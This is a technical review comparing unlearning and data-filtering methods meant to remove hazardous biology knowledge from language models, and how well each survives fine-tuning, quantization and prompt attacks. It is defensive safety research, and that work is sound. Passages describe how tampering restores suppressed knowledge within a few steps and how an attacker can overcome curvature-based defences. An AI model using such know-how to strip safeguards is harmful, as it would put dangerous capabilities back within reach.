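The first two rows show how K-FAC and CIR are alike. In the third, K-FAC greatly enlarges changes along small directions, while CIR leaves them as they are. In the last row, the activation direction is common, but the model's predictions hardly depend on how the layer transforms it. K-FAC penalizes such a change only lightly, while CIR blocks it.

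Sondej and colleagues have since moved CIR closer to K-FAC with RepSelect, which divides each top direction by its singular value instead of setting it to zero. The singular value measures how much of the layer's accumulated weight gradient lies along that direction. Their main experiments take these values from the forget set, but in later tests, taking them from the retain set and dividing by their squares worked better. Dividing by the squares has the same justification as the Gauss-Newton step, because the squared singular values approximate each direction's variance on retain text.

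CIR and K-FADE still differ in important ways. McKinney and colleagues compute both of K-FADE's factors on the retain set, whereas CIR takes its components from the forget set, which Sondej and Yang found worked best. The gradients also come from different losses. K-FAC measures how sensitive the model's own predictions are, while CIR uses the gradients of the unlearning loss.

K-FADE also needs damping, whereas CIR never divides by a variance and needs a cutoff instead. RepSelect adjusts only the 512 largest directions, partly because estimates of the small ones are poor.

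Finally, K-FADE lowers the probability of the forget text, whereas CIR's best results came from disrupting MLP outputs. This may be the most important difference for durability. Like CIR, K-FADE shrinks updates along shared directions, yet its unlearning hardly survived fine-tuning. The tests used different models, forget sets and fine-tuning data, so they do not isolate the cause. But CIR also had little effect on RMU, which suggests that a filter on shared directions needs a suitable loss to make unlearning last.

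## How the methods compare when tested side by side

We can't directly compare the published results of most methods, including K-FADE and CIR, because their developers tested them differently. We need studies that run the same tests on both kinds of method to find out whether changing weights or changing activations keeps knowledge suppressed for longer, and how much each weakens the model's other abilities.

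### Eight methods on one model

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology knowledge tested by WMDP. Two methods, gradient difference and ELM, work on outputs. Five work on activations: RMU, RMU combined with latent adversarial training (LAT), RepNoise, rerouting and PB&J. TAR is the only one that simulates changes to the weights, and it also uses activations. They trained the model with each method on the same 1,600 hazardous passages and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added the TAR model released by its developers, for a total of 65 models.

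They then ran eleven tests to see whether the knowledge would come back. Five searched for prompts and left the model unchanged. The other six, which they call tampering, disturbed the activations, deleted some of the weights, or fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia or biology papers.

To rank the methods before tampering, they used an unlearning score. Let $W$ be WMDP accuracy and $U$ general ability, with a subscript 0 for the original model. Then

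$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

$U$ is a weighted average in which a conversation score counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval, a set of exam questions, count for a quarter each. The overall score is the drop in WMDP accuracy minus the drop in $U$, divided by 0.45, which is the drop in WMDP accuracy that would bring the model down to guessing. A model that guesses on WMDP and loses nothing else therefore scores 1. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 44 points and $U$ by 6, so it scores $(0.44 - 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84$. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 42 points and $U$ by 38, so it scores 0.09.

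Rerouting scored highest at 0.96, followed by ELM at 0.95, PB&J and RMU at about 0.85, RepNoise at 0.78, and RMU with LAT at 0.73. Gradient difference scored 0.17, and TAR scored lowest. These last two methods often failed to write fluent text, with conversation scores of 1.3 and 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

The score does not measure durability, and the order changes considerably when the methods are ranked by accuracy after the most effective tampering test. TAR had the lowest accuracy, at 36%, followed by RMU at 57%. The others ended between 64% and 71%, with ELM back at the original model's level. Among the models that could still hold a conversation, RMU kept the most knowledge suppressed, but it still regained 31 of the 44 percentage points it had lost.

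Recovery was also fast. A single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues report that unlearning can generally be undone within 16 steps, though their appendix lists some runs of up to 50. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points.

The study also tested whether tampering can predict how a model will respond to untried prompts, which matters even for a company that never releases its weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt searches. The same was true of 60 models when fine-tuning was compared with a private test from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might recover. This estimate is less useful for ranking models, because success with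 prompts correlated more closely with success with pruning and with fine-tuning on Wikipedia. The 65 models include many versions from the same training runs, so these counts are weaker evidence than they seem.

Several unlearned models have also given up their knowledge under other kinds of probing.

### How long recovery takes

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how many fine-tuning steps unlearned models took to recover the knowledge. They collected published models unlearned by nine methods, fine-tuned them on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested them on 255 others. A run stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's performance on ordinary text collapsed, or after 510 steps. They repeated this with five learning rates, which control the size of each step, and three random seeds.

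At one shared setting, accuracy reached 61% in 33 steps for rerouting, about 62% in 40 steps for RMU, 61% in 73 steps for NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and 61% in about 126 steps for TAR. The runs stopped soon after accuracy passed 60%, so these final figures do not show how much knowledge a longer run would have recovered.

The original Llama-3.1-8B, which had unlearned nothing, started at only 48% on these questions and needed 30 steps of fine-tuning to pass 60%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning must therefore come from learning how to answer this kind of question, or from facts in the training questions. To pass 60%, the model treated with rerouting needed about 3 more steps than the original, compared with 10 more for RMU, 43 for NPO with SAM and 96 for TAR. The step counts appear to be averages of multiples of ten, so the difference between rerouting and RMU means little.

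TAR slowed recovery about fourfold but did not stop it. This is consistent with the 36% that Che and colleagues found, because their runs lasted at most 50 steps and used biology papers, whereas Rosati and colleagues used questions in the same format as the test. Even at the learning rates that restored the knowledge fastest, TAR took an average of 66 steps to pass 60%.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, TAR had barely moved after 510 steps, finishing at 31%, while NPO with SAM finished at 46%, RMU at 56% and rerouting just under 60%. At the highest rate, TAR took 66 steps and NPO with SAM took 63, so TAR was no longer clearly ahead. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR works, but the results at the highest rate give little reason to run its simulations. Chen and colleagues saw the same sensitivity on TOFU, where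 their lowest learning rate restored almost nothing for any method.

At the shared setting, NPO took 73 steps with SAM and 66 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. SAM made little difference here, although it had clearly helped in its developers' tests against lighter fine-tuning. Most of the delay relative to RMU seems to come from NPO.

Gradient difference had the highest average, at 223 steps, but this figure is misleading. The mean and spread are consistent with two runs that finished after about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit.

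The methods whose models took longest to recover also damaged the models' writing most. TAR and gradient difference left models that failed at conversation, and NPO left one writing nonsense. Models treated with rerouting, ELM, RepNoise and RMU mostly kept their fluency and recovered in only 33 to 40 steps. A badly damaged model may need extra steps just to answer questions properly again, so a slow recovery doesn't show that any knowledge was removed. Damage doesn't guarantee that unlearning lasts, either, since the gradient difference model in the tests by Che and colleagues returned to 67% despite failing at conversation.

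### Durable against which fine-tuning?

Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning the settings for each. They ranked RMU highest for balancing forgetting with retaining general ability. Their durability results depended on the topic of the later fine-tuning.

Methods that work on outputs, such as NPO, generally held up better when the fine-tuning used text from the forget set. Activation-space methods often held up better against unrelated tasks. A second experiment, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, shows how large the difference can be:

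- After fine-tuning on the forget set, NPO's WMDP accuracy was 69% and RMU's was 79%.
- After fine-tuning on school mathematics or one of two language tasks, NPO's was between 53% and 70%, while RMU's was between 32% and 36%.

RMU's advantage matters to a company that fine-tunes models for ordinary customers. NPO's advantage would matter more for open weights, but at 69%, most of the knowledge had probably returned. NPO also destroyed abilities the developer wanted to keep. The NPO version of Qwen solved none of the school mathematics problems, while the RMU version solved 90%, even though their MMLU scores were only four points apart.

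Chen and colleagues found a similar order on TOFU. After ten passes of fine-tuning, the RMU and NPO models had both recovered most of what they had lost. Extraction strength for the forgotten answers was 0.999 out of 1 for the RMU model and 0.820 for the NPO model.

Additions meant to improve durability allow a more direct comparison of weights and activations. In the Llama tests, SAM made NPO more durable against both kinds of fine-tuning, and TAR also did better than plain RMU. Adding LAT to RMU gave no consistent benefit. Che and colleagues also found no benefit from LAT, as RMU with LAT returned to 64% and RMU alone to 57%. Simulating changes to the weights therefore seems to make unlearning more resistant to fine-tuning than simulating changes to activations at one layer does. The evidence is limited because SAM and LAT were added to different base methods, and Rosati and colleagues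 found little benefit from SAM.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also suggests that a term called update matching can help whichever unlearning method it is added to. On TOFU, with a three-billion-parameter Llama, adding the term to gradient difference, RMU, NPO and a method called KLUE reduced how much forgotten knowledge returned after fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning used the forgotten examples or ordinary instructions. The paper reports that it also made RMU more durable on WMDP.

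Fan and colleagues disagree with Che and colleagues about which kind of fine-tuning best predicts resistance to adversarial prompts. Across the twelve methods Fan and colleagues tested, relearning on the forget set was a better predictor than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Che and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning was the better predictor. But they fine-tuned on Wikipedia, while Fan and colleagues used specific tasks such as mathematics, and twelve methods are too few to settle the matter.

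### Should a broken model count as safe?

Rosati and colleagues, like TAR's developers, accept a defence that leaves the model broken after fine-tuning. Other benchmarks penalise or exclude such cases, which can change a method's ranking completely.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Each time, they multiplied the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong by its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The final score reflects this product over the whole run, so a model scores well only if it keeps getting the biology questions wrong and stays accurate on the general benchmarks.

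| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR's error rate averaged 92% over the run, which implies an accuracy of about 8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. It also averaged only 14% on the general benchmarks, so much of its apparent safety came from a general inability to answer questions.

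The gap between LAT and the undefended model is too small to mean much. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The undefended model was also a newer version of Llama. In addition, the product tends to be higher for models that knew little hazardous biology to begin with. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no added defence against tampering.

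*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, searching over 40 configurations for each pair of tampering method and model. To exclude models broken by the tampering, it counted only results where a general ability score fell by no more than 10% of its original value. The models included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with TAR, rerouting and LAT. Every model, defended or not, had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 after tampering.

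The results on this benchmark show how much a defence's reputation can depend on a narrow set of tests, but they don't show that any unlearned biology knowledge came back, because the benchmark measures only whether a model complies with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

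### Rounding the weights

Unlearning might also fail without any further training. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, write the rounding of a block of weights to $N$ bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

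If the largest weight in the block is 0.7, four-bit quantization gives $\Delta = 0.1$. If unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, $\Delta$ is about 0.0055 and the rounded values are 0.320 and 0.342, so the change is preserved.

On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision but about 54% after four-bit rounding. Fan and colleagues saw a similar rebound on MUSE's books. Four-bit rounding raised the NPO model's score on knowledge it was meant to forget from 2 to 30, while eight-bit rounding did not change it. The RMU model's score fell from 24 to 8, but its score on knowledge it was meant to keep also fell, from 60 to 26.

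Rounding did not restore hazardous knowledge, however. On WMDP, the NPO version of Llama scored 28% at every precision. The RMU version went from 27% to 26% with four bits, while its MMLU score fell from 60% to 56%. The Qwen models didn't recover the knowledge either. Rounding therefore seems a much smaller threat than fine-tuning to the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, although the evidence covers only two methods and two models.

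The contrast may come from how the models learned the material. In MUSE, they first learn it through fine-tuning. A small change to the weights may be enough to suppress such recent knowledge, and rounding could easily cancel a change that small. Neither paper tests this explanation. Wang and colleagues instead blame sharp regions of the forget loss, the weakness that SAM is designed to remove.

One remedy rounds the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. In one comparison on MUSE news, it lowered NPO's score after four-bit rounding on the knowledge it was meant to forget from 54 to 29, but the score for retained knowledge also fell, from 49 to 32.

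### The figures together

The table combines the two studies that measured most of these methods on hazardous biology. The accuracies and MMLU scores come from Che and colleagues, and the steps come from the shared setting used by Rosati and colleagues. "After" means after the most effective tampering test. Compute is a rough count of the gradient computations in each training update, based on the methods' published recipes. Empty cells mean no comparable figure exists.

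| Method | Works on | WMDP before | WMDP after | MMLU | Steps to pass 60% | Gradients per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70% | 71% | 64% | 30 | – |
| Gradient difference | Outputs | 25% | 67% | 52% | 223 | 2 |
| ELM | Outputs | 24% | 71% | 59% | 33 | |
| NPO | Outputs | | | | 66 | 2 |
| NPO with SAM | Weights | | | | 73 | 3 |
| TAR | Weights and activations | 28% | 36% | 54% | 126 | About 80 |
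| RMU | Activations | 26% | 57% | 59% | 40 | 2, in early layers only |
| RMU with LAT | Activations | 32% | 64% | 60% | | |
| RepNoise | Activations | 29% | 65% | 59% | 40 | |
| Rerouting | Activations | 26% | 66% | 61% | 33 | 2 |
| PB&J | Activations | 31% | 64% | 63% | | |

Activation-space methods clearly use less computation and preserve more of the model's ability. They lower MMLU scores by one to five points, while TAR lowers them by ten. TAR kept accuracy lowest after tampering, but few people would want to use the resulting model. Rerouting and PB&J look like the best choices here for a company that controls the weights and mainly wants to stop its model from answering. None of the methods in the table would make it safe to release the weights.

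This is a poor test of weight-space methods, because TAR and NPO with SAM are the only ones included. Neither study includes K-FADE or CIR. In its developers' tests, K-FADE relearned biology about as easily as RMU. Rosati and colleagues left out CIR because no public model was available, and they were wary of judging new methods by their own reimplementations. That caution is reasonable, but the methods with the most promising recent results have therefore not been through the same tests as the older ones. Xiao and colleagues did test NPO, RMU and MLP breaking with CIR and with SAM under one protocol, and CIR's results with MLP breaking were far better than we would expect from the table.

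Tuning may also have affected the ranking. Che and colleagues chose each method's settings so that its eight saved versions would show gradual progress and the last would score well, but those settings may not produce the most durable unlearning. Their TAR runs used 200 updates with 16 simulated steps each, for a total of 3,200 simulated steps, compared with 48,000 in the original recipe. They also tested the released TAR model, which had the full training, but more tuning might have given any of these methods a better tradeoff.

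The studies are not fully independent, because Rosati and colleagues took many of their models from those Che and colleagues had released. If a shared model was an unusually weak example of its method, both studies would underrate that method. Almost all the evidence comes from Llama models with eight billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these comparisons of biology unlearning has 14 billion.

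Recovery on WMDP is hard to interpret. A model can gain points by learning which options tend to be right, as the pattern with long answers in the CIR experiments suggested. Rosati and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. Its score rose from 41% to over 60% at the highest learning rate. Some of these points may come from harmless biology, clues in the wording, or the training questions. An unlearned model that returns to 60% may therefore not have recovered everything it lost. Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts reduces this problem, but neither study in the table used it.

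Models can also retain knowledge that multiple-choice tests miss. In the free-answer test by Fan and colleagues, 38% of the ELM model's answers and 18% of the rerouted model's still contained the correct fact, although Che and colleagues had measured both methods at or near guessing on multiple choice. TAR and SimNPO scored 0%, but so would a model that writes nonsense. Che and colleagues also compared WMDP with a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute. Scores on the two were only moderately correlated (0.64), and a model's recovery on WMDP after tampering was a poor guide to its performance on the other evaluation.

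## Whether any later change can last: proofs, data filtering and distillation

In the tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning restored much of the lost biology knowledge in every model except the one trained with TAR, which could barely hold a conversation. CIR's results suggest that other methods may do better. But perhaps no edit to a finished model's weights or activations can last once someone else has the weights and is willing to train them. Researchers have studied this question by analyzing mathematically how fast a model can learn, and by experimenting on models that never learned the harmful material.

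### How curvature limits the speed of learning

Take a loss with two weights:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\left(\kappa_1 x^2 + \kappa_2 y^2\right)$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta\kappa_1$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta\kappa_2$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/\kappa_1$, the first factor falls below $-1$, so $x$ grows in magnitude with every step and training diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others. With $\kappa_1 = 100$ and $\kappa_2 = 1$, a step size of 0.01 shrinks $y$ by 1% per step, so reducing $y$ to a tenth of its original value takes about 230 steps. If $\kappa_1$ rises to 10,000, the step size has to fall to 0.0001, and the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps.

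For a whole model, the largest stable step is roughly $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. K-FADE uses curvature to protect the model's other abilities, but Rosati and colleagues want to use it to block an adversary's fine-tuning. If the developer increases the curvature of the loss enough before releasing the weights, anyone who fine-tunes them has to take steps too small to achieve anything.

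They also considered two other ways to slow learning. A developer could leave the model in a poor minimum that fine-tuning can't escape, but such minima are rare and hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from the values the adversary wants, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks.

### SpecDef: raising curvature without changing outputs

A model that multiplies its input by two weights outputs $abx$. With $a = b = 1$ and $x = 1$, the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(ab - y)^2$ has a curvature of $b^2 = 1$ along $a$. If $b$ is 1,000 and $a$ is 0.001 instead, the model gives the same output for every input, but the curvature along $a$ is a million.

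Rosati and colleagues propose SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which does something similar to weight matrices. It picks a few layers and multiplies their largest singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions, by a large constant. It then inserts an extra layer next to each to cancel the change. They prove a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value that rises with the weight matrix's largest singular value. The edit requires no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

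SpecDef doesn't remove knowledge, so Rosati and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already unlearned biology with ELM. Without SpecDef, this model exceeded 60% accuracy on WMDP biology after 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and its final accuracy was below chance. Three optimisers designed to handle uneven curvature, including the Sophia optimiser that SOUL uses, did not overcome the defence at high enough multipliers. Small multipliers may speed up fine-tuning, because they make the gradients larger without making training unstable.

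SpecDef prevents fine-tuning on any data, whereas TAR still allowed fine-tuning on economics. This is a serious drawback for an open-weight model, since many people download one to adapt it. Rosati and colleagues hope that later work can confine the effect to particular kinds of data.

They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast learning with extra resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, overcoming a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters, and overcoming one 100 times larger took about ten times as many. Even with ten times as many parameters, each training step took less than three times as long.

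Under standard assumptions such as bounded inputs, the theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these methods can prevent accidents, such as a customer unintentionally removing a safeguard, and can deter people with little skill or money. They do not expect the methods to stop a state that wants to develop weapons.

### Flat regions instead of steep ones

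Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that sharp curvature may not slow learning even when the attacker does nothing clever. Some earlier defences tried to maximise the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. They relied on a standard result for gradient descent towards a minimum $\theta^*$:

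$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac1\kappa\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

When $\kappa$ is large, the right-hand side falls slowly, but it is only an upper bound, and the actual distance can fall much faster. In the two-weight example, an adversary who only needs to change $x$ can bring it to zero in a single step of size $1/\kappa_1$, however large the condition number is.

The size of the gradient also matters, because one small step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, and curvature limits only $\eta$. Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much of the harmful loss remains after $t$ steps. The bound is high when the condition number is large and the gradients at those steps are small. They therefore recommend placing the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat.

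The BECON method measures how much the harmful loss $L_H$ would fall if the weights moved a distance $\rho$ in the direction that most helps the adversary, and trains the model to reduce that fall. For small $\rho$, the fall is about $\rho\|\nabla L_H\|$. When the forget loss is gradient ascent, this is the same as the extra term in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). BECON also raises the condition number, which it estimates from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples. It does this by enlarging the largest of these gradients and shrinking the smallest, so this part of the objective partly counteracts the plateau.

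Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON makes unlearned models more resistant to relearning and largely preserves their ability to learn harmless tasks, an advantage over SpecDef. The theory is less secure because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is often false for language models, and covers only plain gradient descent. The plateau term also shares SAM's main weakness, because it depends only on the loss close to the released weights. Rosati and colleagues doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, since lower curvature allows larger steps. BECON's curvature term is meant to prevent this.

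### Removing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Methods that slow learning leave the knowledge in place. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a developer has removed a fact only if the weights contain no information about it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can meet this standard without being slow to relearn the fact.

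Their counterexample has a single weight, $a$. The input $X$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, the right answer is $Y = X$, and the model outputs $aX$. At $a = 0$ the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. If the developer has never trained $a$ on this task, the weight contains no information about the task's data either. The squared-error loss on any set of examples is

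$$L(a) = \tfrac12 (a - 1)^2$$

Its gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one step of size 1 takes the model to $a = 1$, where every answer is right.

The model learns so quickly because the input already contains the answer and only the connection to the output is missing. A language model that has lost its knowledge of hazardous biology but kept the rest of its biology may be in a similar position. But a model cannot infer an organisation's founding date from the question alone. If the weights contain no information about such a fact, fine-tuning on other, independent facts cannot bring it back. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns how quickly a model learns a task when the adversary supplies examples of it.

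Conversely, a model can keep all the information but hardly use it. Suppose a one-weight model starts at zero and learns a label of $+1$ or $-1$ in a single step of size 0.1. Fifty harmless updates then each shrink the weight by 10%, leaving it at about $\pm 0.0005$. The model behaves almost as if it had never been trained on the label, but the sign of the weight still reveals it.

In an experiment on a very small language model, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues removed a skill and measured how long the model took to relearn it. Changing the weights in a way that left the model's outputs the same cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though they ran this comparison only once. They conclude that the amount of information in a released model is not enough to certify that relearning will be slow, but that unlearning and filtering may still be useful.

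### Keeping the knowledge out

The main argument for filtering training data is that a model that never learned hazardous biology has no hidden knowledge of it to restore. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind a large filtering experiment, adds that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

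O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran that experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their filter searches each training document for these terms. Documents with at least two go to a small classifier, which estimates whether the text contains hazardous biology. The search clears more than 90% of documents without the classifier, so the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

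They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, they used a strong filter that skipped the classifier and deleted every document containing at least two of the terms. This removed about 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text for a final, more specialised phase. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase to restore harmless documents, so it removed only 5.0% of that phase's text. To keep the total at 550 billion tokens, they repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models.

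Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second version, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

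O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Half the runs used low-rank fine-tuning, the attack TAR is weakest against. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but quickly undid rerouting, the circuit-breaking method of Zou and colleagues. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2026, reports the same results.

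### Does filtering really slow relearning?

Rosati and colleagues obtained less reassuring results when they included the strongly filtered model in their relearning tests, which used WMDP questions instead of scientific papers. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model took 126 steps to score above 60%, about twice as many as TAR. At a third of that rate, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps, while TAR still passed 60% in 66 steps. The filtered model was clearly more durable than TAR, even though it started from a higher score. But the unlearned models were versions of Llama, so some of the difference may come from the underlying model.

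Rosati, Carbo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the strongly filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart. They fine-tuned both for 293 steps and tested them on held-out WMDP questions. They also tried versions with the same outputs but a different representation of the weights.

| Model | Held-out accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 45.3% |
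| Filtered, represented so that it learns faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, represented so that it learns more slowly | 42.7% |

They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance of its own. Their result is good evidence that the original gap depended partly on how the weights happened to represent each model. But the comparison put only the filtered model in its fastest-learning form, and a fair test would do this for both models. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment, and used plain gradient descent with only three random seeds. The results therefore weaken the claim that filtering is durable, but do not refute it.

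### Filtering together with circuit breaking

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a paper abstract containing its answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test, so filtering offers little protection when a model can search the web or a user pastes in a document.

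Circuit breaking helps because it disrupts activations on the hazardous topic, whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted attempts to elicit the right answer even when the prompt contained the abstract. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when the prompt contained example questions with answers, and when the researchers disturbed the activations directly. In other tests, it performed about as well as filtering alone.

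No model, including those with both data filtering and circuit breaking, withstood a staged attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt. We would expect this from the separate results, since fine-tuning easily undoes circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can use the supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with private weights could use this ability by letting trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use research and withholding the database from everyone else.

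The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, which they expected to work better than leaving it ignorant. They had another language model rewrite the forget set with errors, then added the result to the final phase of training. This method did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

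### When the filter makes mistakes

Data filtering involves a trade-off between missing hazardous text and removing harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at one setting, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

One response is to filter smaller pieces of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better tradeoff than removing whole documents, and that the benefit grows with model size. The paper also describes filtering as imprecise, because its classifier identifies tokens related to a topic, which are not necessarily the ones that teach a dangerous ability.

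Shilov and colleagues instead let the model train on the hazardous text but control where it stores what it learns. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic. In one experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units. If $\theta_f$ stands for the reserved weights and $\theta_r$ for the rest, training treats each kind of text differently:

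- On text labelled hazardous, the gradient updates only $\theta_f$.
- On text labelled harmless, the model runs with $\theta_f$ set to zero and updates only $\theta_r$, so it learns to work without the reserved part.
- On text without a confident label, training proceeds normally and can update both.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

Localisation tolerates labelling mistakes because the reserved weights already specialise in the topic, so hazardous text that the labels missed also tends to update them. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge, filtering became much less effective when it missed even a little Spanish, while localisation lost effectiveness more slowly. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

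In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then counted how many tokens of biology text it needed before its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 85 million |
| Filtering biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
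| Localisation | 92 million |

Localisation matched the strict filter's durability and preserved more general knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. It needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general ability. The developer could also keep a copy of the model from before deletion for approved users, so a single training run would produce both versions. But these models are tiny by current standards, and a higher loss on biology articles does not show that a model lacks particular hazardous facts.

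### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering and localisation both have to begin before the model learns. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) look for a method that works afterwards. They began with a model trained on English and Korean text and another of the same design trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster.

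This is strong evidence against judging unlearning by outputs alone. Training the bilingual model to imitate those outputs hid its Korean but left something in the weights that helped it relearn the language. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with random weights on the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It had never known Korean, and the outputs gave it little to learn from.

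Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. It suggests a simple method, which is to unlearn first with any convenient method and then distil the result into a new model. The drawback is that the new model has to learn everything else from scratch. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

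$N$ is the random noise that developers normally use to initialize a model, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight keeps 40% of its value and receives 6% of the usual noise. The damaged copy then recovers its general abilities by distillation from the unlearned model. A higher $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes recovery slower.

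On the language task and a similar one in arithmetic, the strongest setting was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60 to 80% as much computation, and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The quality of the first step matters because the copy can learn anything harmful the teacher still reveals. In the arithmetic test, RMU left a weaker teacher than a method that maximises output entropy, and distilling that teacher gave worse results.

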